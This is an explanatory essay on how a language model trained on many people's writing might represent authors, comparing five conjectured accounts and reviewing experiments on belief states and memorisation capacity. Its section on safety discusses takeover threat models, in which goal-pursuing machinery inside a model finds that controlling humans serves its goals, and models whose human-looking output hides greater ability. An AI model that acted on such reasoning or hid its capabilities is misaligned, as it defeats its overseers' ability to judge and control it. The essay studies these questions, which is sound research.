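# How a language model trained on many people's writing might represent the author it imitates

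## The question and the five proposed answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing by people as different as scientists, schoolchildren and web forum users, and score it on how well it predicts what comes next. To predict well, the model has to pick up something about who is writing, because a nurse and a conspiracy theorist will finish the same sentence about vaccines differently. An *author variable* is anything that differs between writers and helps to predict their text, such as beliefs, knowledge, skill or style. The training doesn't specify how the model should represent these variables. The model might hold thousands of separate models of people, or one general intellect that it limits to match each writer, or something with no counterpart in human thought.

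Suppose engineers train a model on one woman's writing until its text passes for hers. The model might have learned something like a copy of her, with her knowledge, her gaps and her way of arguing, though the people who raised the question say one could expect this only "very dubiously". A *multi-human imitator*, a single model trained to continue text written by many different people, has no one person to copy. An average of everybody wouldn't work either, because hardly anybody writes like the average.

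Training a model on many people's writing does not guarantee that it can imitate even the style of any one of them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested general-purpose models by having them write reviews in the style of particular reviewers. A review counted as a success if its stylistic distance from the reviewer's own texts fell below a fixed threshold. Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with 29% of its reviews after a simple prompt (the text a user gives a model to answer or continue) and 36% after a more complex one. The other models succeeded with between 0 and 3%. Style is only a small part of a person, and nobody had trained these models specifically on one reviewer's writing, so the results do not show what a model trained to imitate one person would learn.

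### Training a model and looking inside it

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, it receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each token that could follow. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Cohen and Hutter explain in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training slightly adjusts those parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the data. A *base model* is a language model that has had next-token training on a large corpus and no further training.

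A base model learns about both the world and people during training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example of each in *The Persona Selection Model*. Continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28 requires the method of long multiplication. Continuing a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job, requires some grasp of what each of them knows and wants. A *persona* is a character like Linda or David, real or invented, whose text the model can produce.

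People are not good at next-token prediction. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a comparison in which human participants did consistently worse than Fairseq-125M, a small model of roughly the size and quality of GPT-1. This result doesn't show that the model thinks better than people do, but it is a reason not to infer a human-like process from human-like output.

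*Post-training* is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers typically format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the parameters so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. *Fine-tuning* is a broader term for further training an existing model on a narrower dataset or reward, such as a few thousand legal letters or a point for each correct answer to a mathematics problem. Training on a reward is called reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely, rather than teaching the model to match what a person wrote.

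A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, change with every text. Researchers can record these activations. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares personas by telling the model that it is a certain character, averaging its activations at one layer of the network, and measuring how far that average is from the Assistant's average.

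A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Probes also work on other internal numbers. *Personality Latents* (2026) gives each person a learned set of numbers that makes an otherwise unchanged language model write more like that person. A linear probe can find directions among those numbers that match the axes of the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, but these directions are not the main way the people differ. A probe can therefore find a property even when the numbers mostly encode something else.

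Researchers use *steering* to test whether the model uses the information that a probe can detect. They change activations while the model generates text and check whether this causes a behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues, who found activation patterns that were strong when a model processed text by sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic people. When they injected one of these patterns while the model was writing as the Assistant, the Assistant showed the corresponding trait.

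### Where the five accounts come from

Chris van Merwijk published the earliest of the five accounts on 22 May 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. He suggested that a model of many humans might amount to a superhuman model with explicit constraints on its capabilities. He wrote that he had thought about this for about a minute, and later changed that to two minutes and his stated confidence to "somewhat more likely". He said his only real evidence was a vague analogy with another speculative hypothesis, about how very large networks store noisy data.

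Van Merwijk and Joar Skalse (2022) set that idea beside four rivals in a second post, *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?*, published less than two hours after the first. They reported spending less than an hour on the list and called the proposals idealised and "probably each individually wrong". Neither post contains an experiment. The accounts are conjectures, but they are worth considering because they are specific enough to give conflicting predictions that researchers can check.

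| Account | How the model represents the author | Where ability sits | How the author enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table | A separate model of each person or group | Separate for each author | The model selects one |
| Latent-space | A point in a continuous space of possible authors | Divided up: the point turns knowledge and skills on or off | The model estimates the point |
| Constraint | Memorised limits for particular groups and contexts | One shared, idealised, more than human ability | The model selects the limits |
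| Meta-reasoner | Conclusions about what the author knows, believes and feels | One shared, more than human model of the world | The model reasons about the author |
| Psychologist | A character whom the model plays as an actor would | One shared, more than human mind with human-like tools | The model reasons about the author |

The five accounts give different explanations of how a model could correctly predict a teenager's mistake in a chemical formula on a homework exercise. On the lookup-table account, the model runs its routine for that sort of teenager, and the routine doesn't contain the right formula. On the latent-space account, it places the writer in a region where that piece of chemistry is switched off. On the constraint account, it has the right formula available, but a memorised limit blocks it. On the meta-reasoner account, it infers from the text that the writer believes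 the wrong formula, without working through the exercise as a student would. On the psychologist account, it does the chemistry, gets the right answer, and then works out what the teenager would have written.

All five accounts predict the wrong formula, but they differ most over ability. Under the lookup-table and latent-space accounts, skill belongs to particular authors or regions of the latent space, so a prompt that points to a poor chemist produces poor chemistry because nothing better is running. Under the constraint, meta-reasoner and psychologist accounts, the model has better chemistry knowledge that is shared across all authors, even though its output doesn't show it.

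Whether the model selects an author or reasons about one also matters for new combinations of traits. A model that selects must already have something suitable stored, while one that reasons can start from separate facts about a writer (she knows this, she has never heard of that, she is angry) and produce a sentence that nobody like her has ever written. The meta-reasoner and the psychologist both reason this way, but they differ in the rest of their thinking. Van Merwijk and Skalse describe the meta-reasoner as doing nothing directly like what an individual human does, while the psychologist thinks about mathematics or history with the same kinds of cognitive tools that people use.

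Real networks may well fit more than one of these accounts. The LessWrong page for *The persona selection model* includes a sketch in which one part of the network simulates authors and additional circuitry selects which author properties to feed it. This sketch is a version of the latent-space account if the additional circuitry only estimates where the author falls among known types of writer, but it is close to the meta-reasoner if that circuitry infers what the author must know. A model could also have something like a dedicated routine for a politician with thousands of published speeches and use general inference for an unfamiliar writer.

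### Two tests

The accounts can make the same predictions about ordinary text, so Van Merwijk and Skalse apply two further tests. The first is how the model handles authors who are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike those in its training text. The second is how much fine-tuning can change the model.

The lookup-table account predicts that a model will imitate an unfamiliar author by blending people it already represents, and that the blend will still look like a typical human. The meta-reasoner should do better because it can reason about how beliefs fit together. Van Merwijk and Skalse imagine a prompt that seems to come from a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump, when every Trump supporter in the training text was Christian. A meta-reasoner could work out how the two sets of views would combine and write something realistic. They expect much the same of the psychologist. They give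 no prediction here for the latent-space account, which could do well or badly depending on whether religion and politics vary independently in the space or share one direction.

The constraint account leads to the strangest prediction. If the model memorises human limits separately for each group and context, it may have learned no limit for a context far from all of them, and Van Merwijk suggested that its full ability could then show. A sufficiently odd prompt would make the model write like an ordinary person under the lookup-table account, like a believable new person with human failings under the meta-reasoner account, and like something abler than any person under the constraint account. A test would therefore have to score competence as well as realism.

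The accounts also differ on what fine-tuning would do. With a lookup table, it changes little, and the model ends up imitating a slightly different human. With a latent space, a superhuman system is hard to reach because every point activates some capabilities and suppresses others, so there may be no point that activates them all. On the constraint account, fine-tuning could lift the limits fairly quickly, at least in specific contexts. For the meta-reasoner, Van Merwijk and Skalse propose that reinforcement learning could in effect set the imagined author to someone who knows everything, is very rational and can plan in any domain. The model would then use its shared world model to work out what such an author would write, and the result could be more capable than anything in the training data. The same prediction applies to the psychologist account.

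So if fine-tuning gave a model superhuman ability, that would count against the lookup-table and latent-space accounts, but it wouldn't help to choose among the other three. It would count against those two only if the ability was already in the base model. Training on a reward can also build a new skill, and a lookup table that gained a large new entry this way would look like a model whose existing superhuman ability had been released. Quick gains from a small amount of training are better evidence that the ability was already stored, but neither post gives a threshold for "quick".

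### Why the answer matters for safety

Some people concerned about dangerous AI have hoped that imitating humans would be a safe way to build AI. They hope that an imitator would both stay within human limits and keep to human motives. *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes that laboratories should stick to imitating humans if that works, and describes the remaining challenge of persuading them all to do so as "neither trivial nor hopeless".

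*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* rejects the casual argument for the first part, which is that people wrote the training text, so a model can do its job by modelling people and training doesn't push it to become anything more. The argument comes closest to being true under the lookup-table account, but even then a model could outperform the people it learned from. The Kempner Institute's *Transcendence* gives the example of Ben, who has never played chess and faces a decent player while an auditorium full of weak players shouts out moves for him. Some of them will miss a threat to his queen, but if more of them see it, the most popular suggestion will be better than what many of them would have played alone. A model that pools its authors in this way could beat each of them without containing a stronger player.

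An imitator could also exceed the human level in other ways. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points to tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments without being able to state it. A model that predicts those judgments must contain the knowledge in some form, and engineers might use it in ways those people could not. The essay also called the evidence for superhuman performance in the systems of 2023 unclear. The constraint, meta-reasoner and psychologist accounts add the possibility that an imitator already has the extra ability and that its human-looking text gives a poor estimate of it.

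Cohen and Hutter make the most direct case for safety based on motives. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and training pushes models to be indistinguishable from people. Cohen and Hutter therefore ask for a high degree of rigour from anyone who claims that a good imitator would be deadly, and they rebut six such claims.

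One of the six arguments applies to the accounts that put a powerful reasoner inside the model. It holds that a model able to simulate people pursuing goals must contain machinery for pursuing goals, and that this machinery could find that controlling humans serves its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that such machinery must be given a goal and a set of available actions, and that the plan it returns has no effect unless something carries it out. The argument is harder to rebut under the psychologist account than under the lookup-table account, because the psychologist account puts one very capable mind behind every character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether current assistants have sources of agency outside the Assistant persona.

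Their argument also covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners, which choose actions to maximise reward even when they could infer that people wanted something else. The argument applies fully to a base model, but it applies to an assistant post-trained with rewards only to the extent that the assistant still imitates after that training. On the constraint and meta-reasoner accounts, more than human ability could emerge during this post-training.

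Faithful imitation would not settle the question of motives either. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shared the worry that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A system more capable than any of the authors it learned from could face circumstances that none of them ever faced, and its training text would contain no examples of human conduct to copy in those circumstances.

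## What accurate prediction requires of the model, and what it leaves open

The five accounts disagree about what happens inside a model, but each describes a model that predicts its training text well. The mathematics of prediction determines part of what any such model must compute.

### A weighted mixture of authors

Suppose that either a nurse or a conspiracy theorist has begun a sentence about vaccines, and a predictor has to continue it without knowing which of them is writing. It can do no better than work out how probable each writer is, given the words so far, and weight their likely continuations accordingly. With more possible authors, the sum gets longer:

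P(next token | text so far) = Σ over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, author)

The weights, P(author | text so far), are the *posterior over authors*, meaning the probability of each possible author given the text so far. Bayes' rule gives these weights by multiplying each author's share of the training text (the prior) by the probability that this author would have written the tokens so far, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. If the nurse and the conspiracy theorist are equally common and the sentence opens with a phrase that the theorist uses four times as often, the weights become 80% for the theorist and 20% for the nurse. If the theorist would write "safe" next with probability 0.05 and the nurse with probability 0.6, the ideal prediction for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. An "author" in this formula can be a person, a group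 or any combination of author variables.

Training pushes a model towards this mixture because of how it scores predictions. The usual score, log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a quarter gives two bits, and zero gives an infinite loss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that in each context the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones in the data. If many people wrote the data and nothing labels the author, the true probabilities are those of the mixture.

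A model that imitated an imaginary average person would score badly, because someone halfway between the nurse and the theorist would give little probability to the words either of them uses. A fixed blend of everyone's predictions covers those words, but it predicts no better on page ten than on page one because it never uses the text to narrow down the author. Predicting only from the most likely author also fails. In the example, the nurse is writing one time in five, and the model's loss would be unlimited on any word of hers that the theorist never uses.

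Not having the author's name adds little to the mixture's total loss. The probability it gives to a whole document is at least the true author's prior times the probability that this author would write the document. Its total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/prior) bits higher than that of a perfect predictor given the author's name. For a million equally common authors, this bound is about 20 bits, however long the document is.

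### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a small artificial encyclopedia whose authors' beliefs are known exactly. It has three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions they believe. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, although individual articles by A-type and B-type authors don't.

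Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text in order and carries forward a hidden state, here 512 numbers. The training text marked where each article began and ended but included nothing about who wrote it.

When the trained model wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the model's internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type in 98% of new articles. Andreas could also control the type by setting the model's initial state. When he set it to the average state from A-type articles, the model produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise.

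Andreas doesn't say how close 98% is to the best possible result, but a short calculation, which is not in his paper, gives that maximum. The calculation assumes that the A and B sets are the same size and don't overlap, and that authors may repeat themselves. An O-type author then picks from the A set half the time, so each further A proposition halves the odds that the author is O-type rather than A-type, while a single B proposition would rule out A-type.

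| A propositions so far, with none from B | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next proposition is from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 |

After five propositions, a perfect observer is wrong only when an O-type author's propositions all happen to come from the same set, which makes the author look A-type or B-type. The probability of this for an O-type author is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, and a third of the authors are O-type, so the best possible accuracy is 1 − (1/3)(1/16), or about 98%. On these assumptions, the LSTM's state held practically all the information about the author that five propositions can give.

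Under the same assumptions, the mixture predicts articles better on average than a fixed blend of the three types. The blend always gives even odds on whether the next proposition comes from A or B, so its loss over an article is ten bits. The mixture's loss is about 1.6 bits on an article by an A-type or B-type author and about 11.6 bits, slightly worse than the blend's, on most articles by an incoherent O-type author. Its average loss is roughly 4.9 bits.

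The LSTM's own articles were less exact, with 36% consistent only with an O-type author, compared with about 33% for a perfect mixture. Some may have begun as A-type or B-type and then included a proposition that didn't fit, although a difference this small could also be due to chance in sampling. A model like this narrows towards one author type as it writes, rather than choosing one at the start. The first proposition it samples happens to come from one set, which shifts the mixture weights for the next.

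Andreas points out that real people don't list random facts, and that their beliefs are too complicated to write down as sets of propositions. Real models of the time also kept to one author less reliably. In one of his GPT-3 samples, the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls her mother always making it for her as a child. The experiment shows that next-token training can produce a usable representation of the author without labels, but models trained on web text may not hold one as clean.

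### Networks that track hidden states

The type of author in Andreas's encyclopedia stays the same throughout an article, but other hidden influences, such as the topic or the stage of an argument, change as a text goes on. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a simple machine for generating text with changing hidden influences. It has a few hidden states and moves between them with fixed probabilities, emitting a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and can at best assign a probability to each state. Researchers call this list of probabilities the *belief state*, though the term doesn't imply belief in the human sense.

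If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division only makes the new probabilities add up to one. The posterior over authors is a special case in which each author has a separate group of hidden states, with no route between groups, and the total probability in a group is the posterior for that author. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating the users represented in training data this way. A model would have to infer both which user is writing and which state that user's text has reached.

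Shai and colleagues tested simpler cases, including the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states. Every belief state is therefore a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on tokens from this process. They fitted a linear map from its *residual stream*, the running list of activations to which each layer adds its output, to the belief states predicted by theory. The fractal appeared in a flat two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional stream. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the fractal collapsed to a point.

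A second process emits two random bits and then a bit that depends on both. Many of its belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). In this case, the information was divided among several layers. Similarly, a clue to an author's politics may make no difference to the next word but a large difference two paragraphs later, and a model that discards the clue will predict that later text less accurately.

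A network can reach the right belief state without applying the formula above. Bayes' rule updates the belief state one token at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that in small networks trained on Mess3, attention adds up a separate correction from each earlier token, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. This produces a different fractal from the ideal one, which the next part of the network reshapes into something close to the ideal.

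Networks also tend to split a complicated belief state into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the five separately takes 10 in total. Nearly all the variation in the trained networks' activations fitted into about 11 dimensions, with each process in its own nearly perpendicular subspace, even in networks large enough to hold the full 242. If author variables behaved like these processes, a network could represent a writer's religion and politics separately and combine them freely. However, the experiment did not involve authors, and religion and politics are correlated in real people.

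A conversation has several authors who react to one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, modelled this with pairs of simple automata, each taking the other's output as its input. Their transformer held a separate belief state for each automaton, and linear probes recovered both almost perfectly. Replacing one of these states with one from a different history shifted the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This edit did not work well on some of the processes they tried.

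All of these networks trained only on artificial tokens. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. He had an existing language model write 400,000 short documents while he steered its activations in one of eight directions, which changed about every twenty tokens. He then trained a new model of 110 million parameters on the text alone. A probe on the new model identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text. The fit to the ideal observer's belief state was only moderate, with an R² of 0.49. A model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, instead of moving to a neighbouring one, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and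 only a little from learning how they follow one another.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open models without further training. They gave each model a 20,000-letter prompt from each of 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. Steering the activations towards another belief state moved the predictions towards those it implied, while steering towards a randomly chosen one did not. Balcells and colleagues had picked HMMs that these models predict well, and they acknowledge that the models may represent some other quantity from which a probe can calculate the belief state. The results are evidence that real language models can track a hidden state through a long prompt, but that state belonged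 to a letter generator, which is much simpler than a person.

### Whether predicting people is harder than being one

The mixture is the target of training, and it may be very hard to reach. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting what people write is harder than being any of the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the page chose the texts and then computed the hashes. A model that processes the page from left to right gets each hash first, so it would have to reverse the hash to predict the text.

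Under the mixture formula, an author has to write only one continuation, while an ideal predictor needs probabilities for everything that author might write, the same for every other plausible author, and the weights between them. Yudkowsky adds that authors can spend hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. People can also make mistakes without understanding them, but a predictor has to anticipate those mistakes. He compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone's errors without being prone to them herself, which is close to the psychologist account. Predicting text can also require modeling more than its human author. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of a person typing up games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and posting them online.

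Yudkowsky concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. He also doubted that a model mainly simulates people and uses a lesser mechanism to choose whom to simulate, because working out exactly who is writing seems harder than simulating them. This counts against any version of the lookup-table account in which selecting the author is the easy part.

In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a model would become much smarter than people in the limit, but objected that the difficulty of a perfect score has little bearing on a model that is nowhere near one. In his analogy, one player in a game of rock paper scissors sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that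 wins a third of its games hasn't done anything difficult. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual score at prediction was probably much easier than matching humans at the human task.

The objection applies to the hash example. A model that never learns to reverse hashes predicts a few unusual pages badly, but this barely affects its overall performance. The example shows that the training objective continues to reward improvement beyond the human level, but it doesn't show that a given model has passed that level.

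Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing a direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with a prediction of what someone would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the written reasoning gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps. He expected each method to do better in some respects. Thinking in order to predict the author fits the meta-reasoner and psychologist accounts, while thinking by predicting the author fits the lookup-table account.

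Jan Kulveit, another commenter, replied that people and models alike have limited resources, so the useful question is which method of prediction uses the fewest. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produces it. For example, we can predict the answers of a student who always drops the minus sign by doing the sum and dropping the minus sign. This supports the idea that a model runs something like the author's own procedure, at least for errors of that kind. Kulveit thought that predicting random slips in detail was about as realistic as predicting lottery numbers, and a mixture needs only their frequency.

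A later reviewer on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a bolder claim about what the trained model is. The same complaint applies to the term *simulator*, since the pseudonymous writer janus, quoted in a comment on the post, defines it by a training objective of ideal Bayesian prediction. Yudkowsky has since affirmed a narrower claim, that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which algorithm the model uses to predict.

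### Five ways to compute the same mixture

The formula for the ideal mixture specifies only the final probabilities, and each of the five accounts can produce them on familiar text. With a lookup table, the model stores a predictor for each author or group and adds up their outputs, weighted by the posterior. With a latent space, it spreads the weights over a continuous range of possible authors instead of a list. On the constraint account, it computes each author's term by using the shared ability under that author's limits. The meta-reasoner and the psychologist may have no separate predictors, and instead work out how likely the writer is to hold each belief and what they would then say.

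The loss can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same probabilities, and it doesn't measure predictions on texts that never occur in training. Riechers and colleagues' result determines the best prediction only for contexts in the data, so two models could make the same predictions on every document in the corpus and still write quite differently when imitating the Zen Buddhist Trump supporter.

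Finding the posterior inside a model doesn't show which account is right either. A model that works like a lookup table would need it to choose an entry, and one that works like a psychologist would need something similar to decide whom to play. Andreas's probe would have succeeded under any of the five accounts. Balcells and colleagues similarly warn about accuracy, since a model could match the scores they measured by using a rule of thumb based on the last few tokens.

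Even the division of a text into authors is partly a choice. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process producing two streams of tokens can be described as two agents reacting to each other, whether or not two agents produced the streams. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text. They expect networks to track the states of the smallest such model. They did not test whether their networks contain a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

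If the accounts imply the same loss, other pressures on training, such as limited capacity and a bias toward simplicity, must determine which one describes the model. Storing three types of author separately takes little capacity, but a full model for each of several million people would repeat English grammar several million times. A lookup table of individuals is therefore implausible, although a table of groups with shared parts could still fit. The simplest solution may be one general ability with a short list of limits for each group, or it may be a few copied human habits that never add up to a general ability. The answer depends on what is simple for a neural network to encode, which may differ from what is simple to describe in English.

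A network can keep an imperfect solution that it found early in training, and how long it trains may determine whether it moves to a better one. In a 2026 study, Shai and colleagues added noise that made it impossible to track the five processes separately without loss. Their networks still began by tracking them separately, in about ten dimensions. With little noise, the networks kept this representation throughout training, even though a larger one would have predicted better. With more noise, they expanded it later in training.

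A model can predict a process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite an example in which the process generates two random bits and a third that depends on them, and the model is a transformer with parameters set by hand. The network they trained on the same process did represent the belief states linearly.

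## A separate model of each person or group

On the lookup-table account, a language model first infers who probably wrote the prompt, which could be a particular person or a subculture such as amateur beekeepers. It then predicts the next words by running the subroutine that training built for that person or group. The beekeepers' subroutine may contain a lot about mites and almost nothing about tax law, and it can't draw on a shared store of knowledge to fill that gap. If the author's identity is uncertain, the model can average the predictions of several subroutines, weighting each by the probability that its author wrote the prompt.

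The beekeepers' routine in such a table can answer a question as a beekeeper would, even if no beekeeper in the training text discussed it. The table is therefore not a store of memorised sentences. A model could recite a famous speech word for word under any of the five accounts, not only this one.

The account also differs from a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a network contains many smaller networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers fix the number of experts, but the experts learn how to divide the work during training, and the division need not follow authors. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models with 32 experts could store only about 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size, while using just 8.8% of their parameters at a time. So a network can keep most of its knowledge in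 parts that are idle at any given moment, as a lookup table would have to. The result doesn't show whether any expert corresponds to a kind of person, and an ordinary network could contain a lookup table without any visible division into parts.

Because the model mixes routines, this account predicts that it will imitate an unfamiliar author with a blend of familiar ones. For the Zen Buddhist Trump supporter, the model could mix a routine for Buddhists with one for Christian Trump supporters, but neither routine represents how the two sets of views fit together. The blend is also unstable. The weight on each routine shifts as the model writes, as in Andreas's encyclopedia, so the text is likely to end up imitating one familiar type.

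The prediction that fine-tuning yields only a slightly different human assumes that fine-tuning adjusts an existing routine, or changes which one the model selects, rather than adding a large new entry. Storage limits alone would not prevent a new entry. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that engineers often train in place of the whole model. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, an adapter stored at least 2 bits of random text per adapter parameter. At that rate, an adapter with a million parameters could hold about two million bits.

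### How much a model can store

Separate routines take up storage, and two groups have measured how much a language model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They drew these details at random from lists of known length, so they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must hold to answer as accurately as it did. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training, and 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

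Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried exactly 704 bits. They measured how many bits the trained model saved when used to compress the data. The total saving stopped rising beyond a certain amount of data, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.83 for those trained in 32-bit precision. Their headline figure is 3.6. These models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a very large model is an extrapolation.

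The two results are compatible because a fact that a model can retrieve in answer to a question is harder to store than a raw string. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats them as the ends of a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But the constant depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained transformers on random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter.

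Suppose, for illustration, that a training corpus has 100 million authors and that a separate model of each takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Together, the author models would take 10¹⁴ bits. This is about 28 times what a language model with a trillion parameters can store at the highest of these rates, which is about 3.6 × 10¹² bits. The last column below shows how much space each author would get instead.

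| Measurement | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Bits per author, for 100 million authors and a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 36,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 20,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 10,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 7,800 |

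Even 36,000 bits is only 4.5 kilobytes, or about 750 words of plain text. That is far too little to store a separate command of English, let alone of beekeeping. But the million bits in the calculation was a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Going by the lengths of Allen-Zhu and Li's lists, an invented biography takes only about 50 bits, so 36,000 bits could record a lot about how one author differs from others. The storage argument therefore rules out a table of complete, separate people, but not a table of short descriptions that shared machinery turns into text. A model of that second kind would be closer to the latent-space account.

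The training text also limits what a model can learn about a person. Someone who posted 500 words online has supplied at most a few thousand bits of information, so no model could learn a million bits about them. Repetition matters too, and a politician's views may appear on thousands of pages while most people's appear once. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that diluting the useful text with seven times as much junk cut a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, when training showed each fact 100 times. Starting every useful passage with a special token, which they compare to a web domain name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Such a label could help a model store some sources in detail while keeping very little about the rest.

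When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. They began to predict unseen text better only with larger datasets. Morris and colleagues theorise that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. Commercial models are well past this point. One that they mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text.

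### Groups, famous authors and rare cases

The table would fit in the model if its entries were groups, or if only authors with a great deal of text got their own. A hundred thousand groups at a million bits each would use 10¹¹ bits, about 3% of the capacity of the trillion-parameter model. That leaves the problem of how to represent people who fit none of the big groups, and there is a theoretical argument that a good learner can't ignore them.

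Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a classifier, such as a program that names the birds in photographs. Its data contain many subpopulations (one species from behind, another in flight), of which a few are common and most are rare. Feldman says a learner has memorised an example's label if it gives the right label when that example is in the training data, but probably wouldn't if only that example were left out.

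If a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training data, memorising its label is useless if the learner will never meet it again, but helps if the subpopulation is common enough to have a good chance of turning up in the next batch of photographs. The learner can't tell from a single example which is true, so the best policy is to memorise every such label. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the nth most common subpopulation is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

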